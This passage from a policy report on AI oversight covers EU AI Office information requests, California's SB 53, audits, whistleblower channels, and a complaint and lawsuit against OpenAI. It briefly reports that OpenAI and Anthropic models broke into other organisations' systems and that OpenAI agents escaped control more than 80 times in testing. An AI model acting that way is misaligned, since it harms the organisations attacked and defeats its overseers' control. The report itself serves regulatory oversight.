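A bank must report a customer who deposits $4,000 three times in one day, whatever the reason. If the customer spreads the deposits over three days, the report isn't automatic, but the bank must file a different kind if it suspects an attempt to avoid the rule. Prosecutors must prove that purpose to convict anyone of structuring. The US tax agency used to seize small firms' bank accounts mainly because of their pattern of deposits, and some of these firms had innocent reasons for keeping deposits small. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from an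 illegal source or was used to conceal another crime.

The banking rules would be a sensible model for AI. A regulator could add up changes across releases automatically, ask questions when a pattern looks suspicious, and penalize deliberate splitting only when it has proof of purpose. It could then find most of the totals hidden by splitting without accusing anyone.

### What the AI Office can demand

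Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and ask them to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

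A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought and set a deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Officials can therefore ask for every result on a named test since a given date, but not for everything a developer has left out. The register helps them choose the test and the date.

The request must also warn the developer that it can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The penalty for incomplete information is the most useful here, because a developer can leave a result out of a system card without writing anything false. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It could fill in much of the register by running one anchor test on several models under the same conditions.

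The office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The office also sent them guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. Another set, sent to a larger group of companies, covered copyright and training data.

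The safety requests followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reporting. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

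*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Asking for the total number was a good idea, since outsiders can't work it out from posts about individual incidents. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

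### American penalties, audits and whistleblowers

In California, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, such as failing to publish a required document or making a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Under the EU's 3% ceiling, the same company could face a fine of up to $600 million.

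Because the penalty is per violation, a developer that failed to report five substantial updates could in principle pay five penalties. But if each update was too small to require a report, the developer committed no violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the Attorney General's rule-making power from the final bill, so the office can't close this gap by defining "substantially modified" in a regulation. California's Department of Technology can, however, recommend that the legislature change the law.

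AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares Illinois's law with those of California and New York. Illinois is due to add audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the register is complete, which is hard to do from submitted documents alone. But if the audit covers one model at a time, the auditor could miss the same totals as a reader of system cards.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose catastrophic risks and lets them sue, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who knows about an unfiltered route to a model might have to rely on more general laws. In Europe, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel in 2025. According to Mätzler, the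 AI Office has since launched one, along with a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

Even a tip as short as "we tested a model that isn't on your list" is valuable, because officials can look for the other details themselves.

### The first complaint and the first lawsuit

The best-known complaint under SB 53 so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as "High" for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with high hacking ability. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

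OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined this ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

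This dispute is about safeguards, not hidden results. Still, the Midas Project found the problem much as an official with a register would, by comparing a framework, a new system card and an older model's scores. The case also resembles the fourth warning sign, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model it affected. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if staff had written down that interpretation before they knew the model's results. A regulator, unlike the Midas Project, could ask for records of this.

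The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and a brief search found no later outcome. Other developers are therefore unsure whether they may clarify a framework in the system card of the model it applies to. Even a short public decision that OpenAI had done nothing wrong would have helped them.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had endangered and misled the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its title, not SB 53. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation and a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models.

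Part of the complaint alleges incomplete disclosure, stating that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Officials can compare that total with the incidents OpenAI has described publicly and ask about the rest.

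The court has not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can publish a lot about one incident while disclosing very little about how many others there were.

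### Public comparison tools

Outsiders have started to build simple versions of the register. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents the system cards of nine developers as 28 trading cards. Visitors can compare models, see what changed between generations and look for gaps in the reporting. Nine of the cards cover OpenAI's models from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the main line of releases is easy to follow.

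Building such a list from published reports also leaves gaps. The set has no card for Anthropic's internal Model 2, or for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, whose results OpenAI published in an appendix to Astra's system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* notes that in 2025 some companies had published no report on their flagship models.

A comparison tool can also show scores side by side that aren't comparable. Free Systems gives Astra 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 99.9% with a setup that used features designed by OpenAI. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which it uses to compare different developers' models on equal terms. Someone who compared the higher figure with another model's standard score would greatly overestimate the difference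 between the models.

### Whether regulators have enough people

Keeping a register wouldn't take a large staff. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to five to 15 developers. If 15 developers each add 20 entries a year, and an official needs two weeks per entry, the register would take 600 weeks of work a year, or about 14 full-time staff. If the rules covered 100 developers, it would take about 90.

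Testing the models would take far more people and rarer skills. In 2025, the same group wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. It also warned that nobody in the unit was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI, because everyone was busy with urgent deadlines. The Commission says it is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until it can use them, it mostly has to rely on scores from developers and outside evaluators.

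In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Records of computing power would also help a regulator check the register, because a large training run that doesn't match any listed model is a sign that a model is missing from it.

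California has a similar problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Hiring will be part of the difficulty, because regulators and developers want the same experts. One person who wrote or advised on the report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, while another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI.
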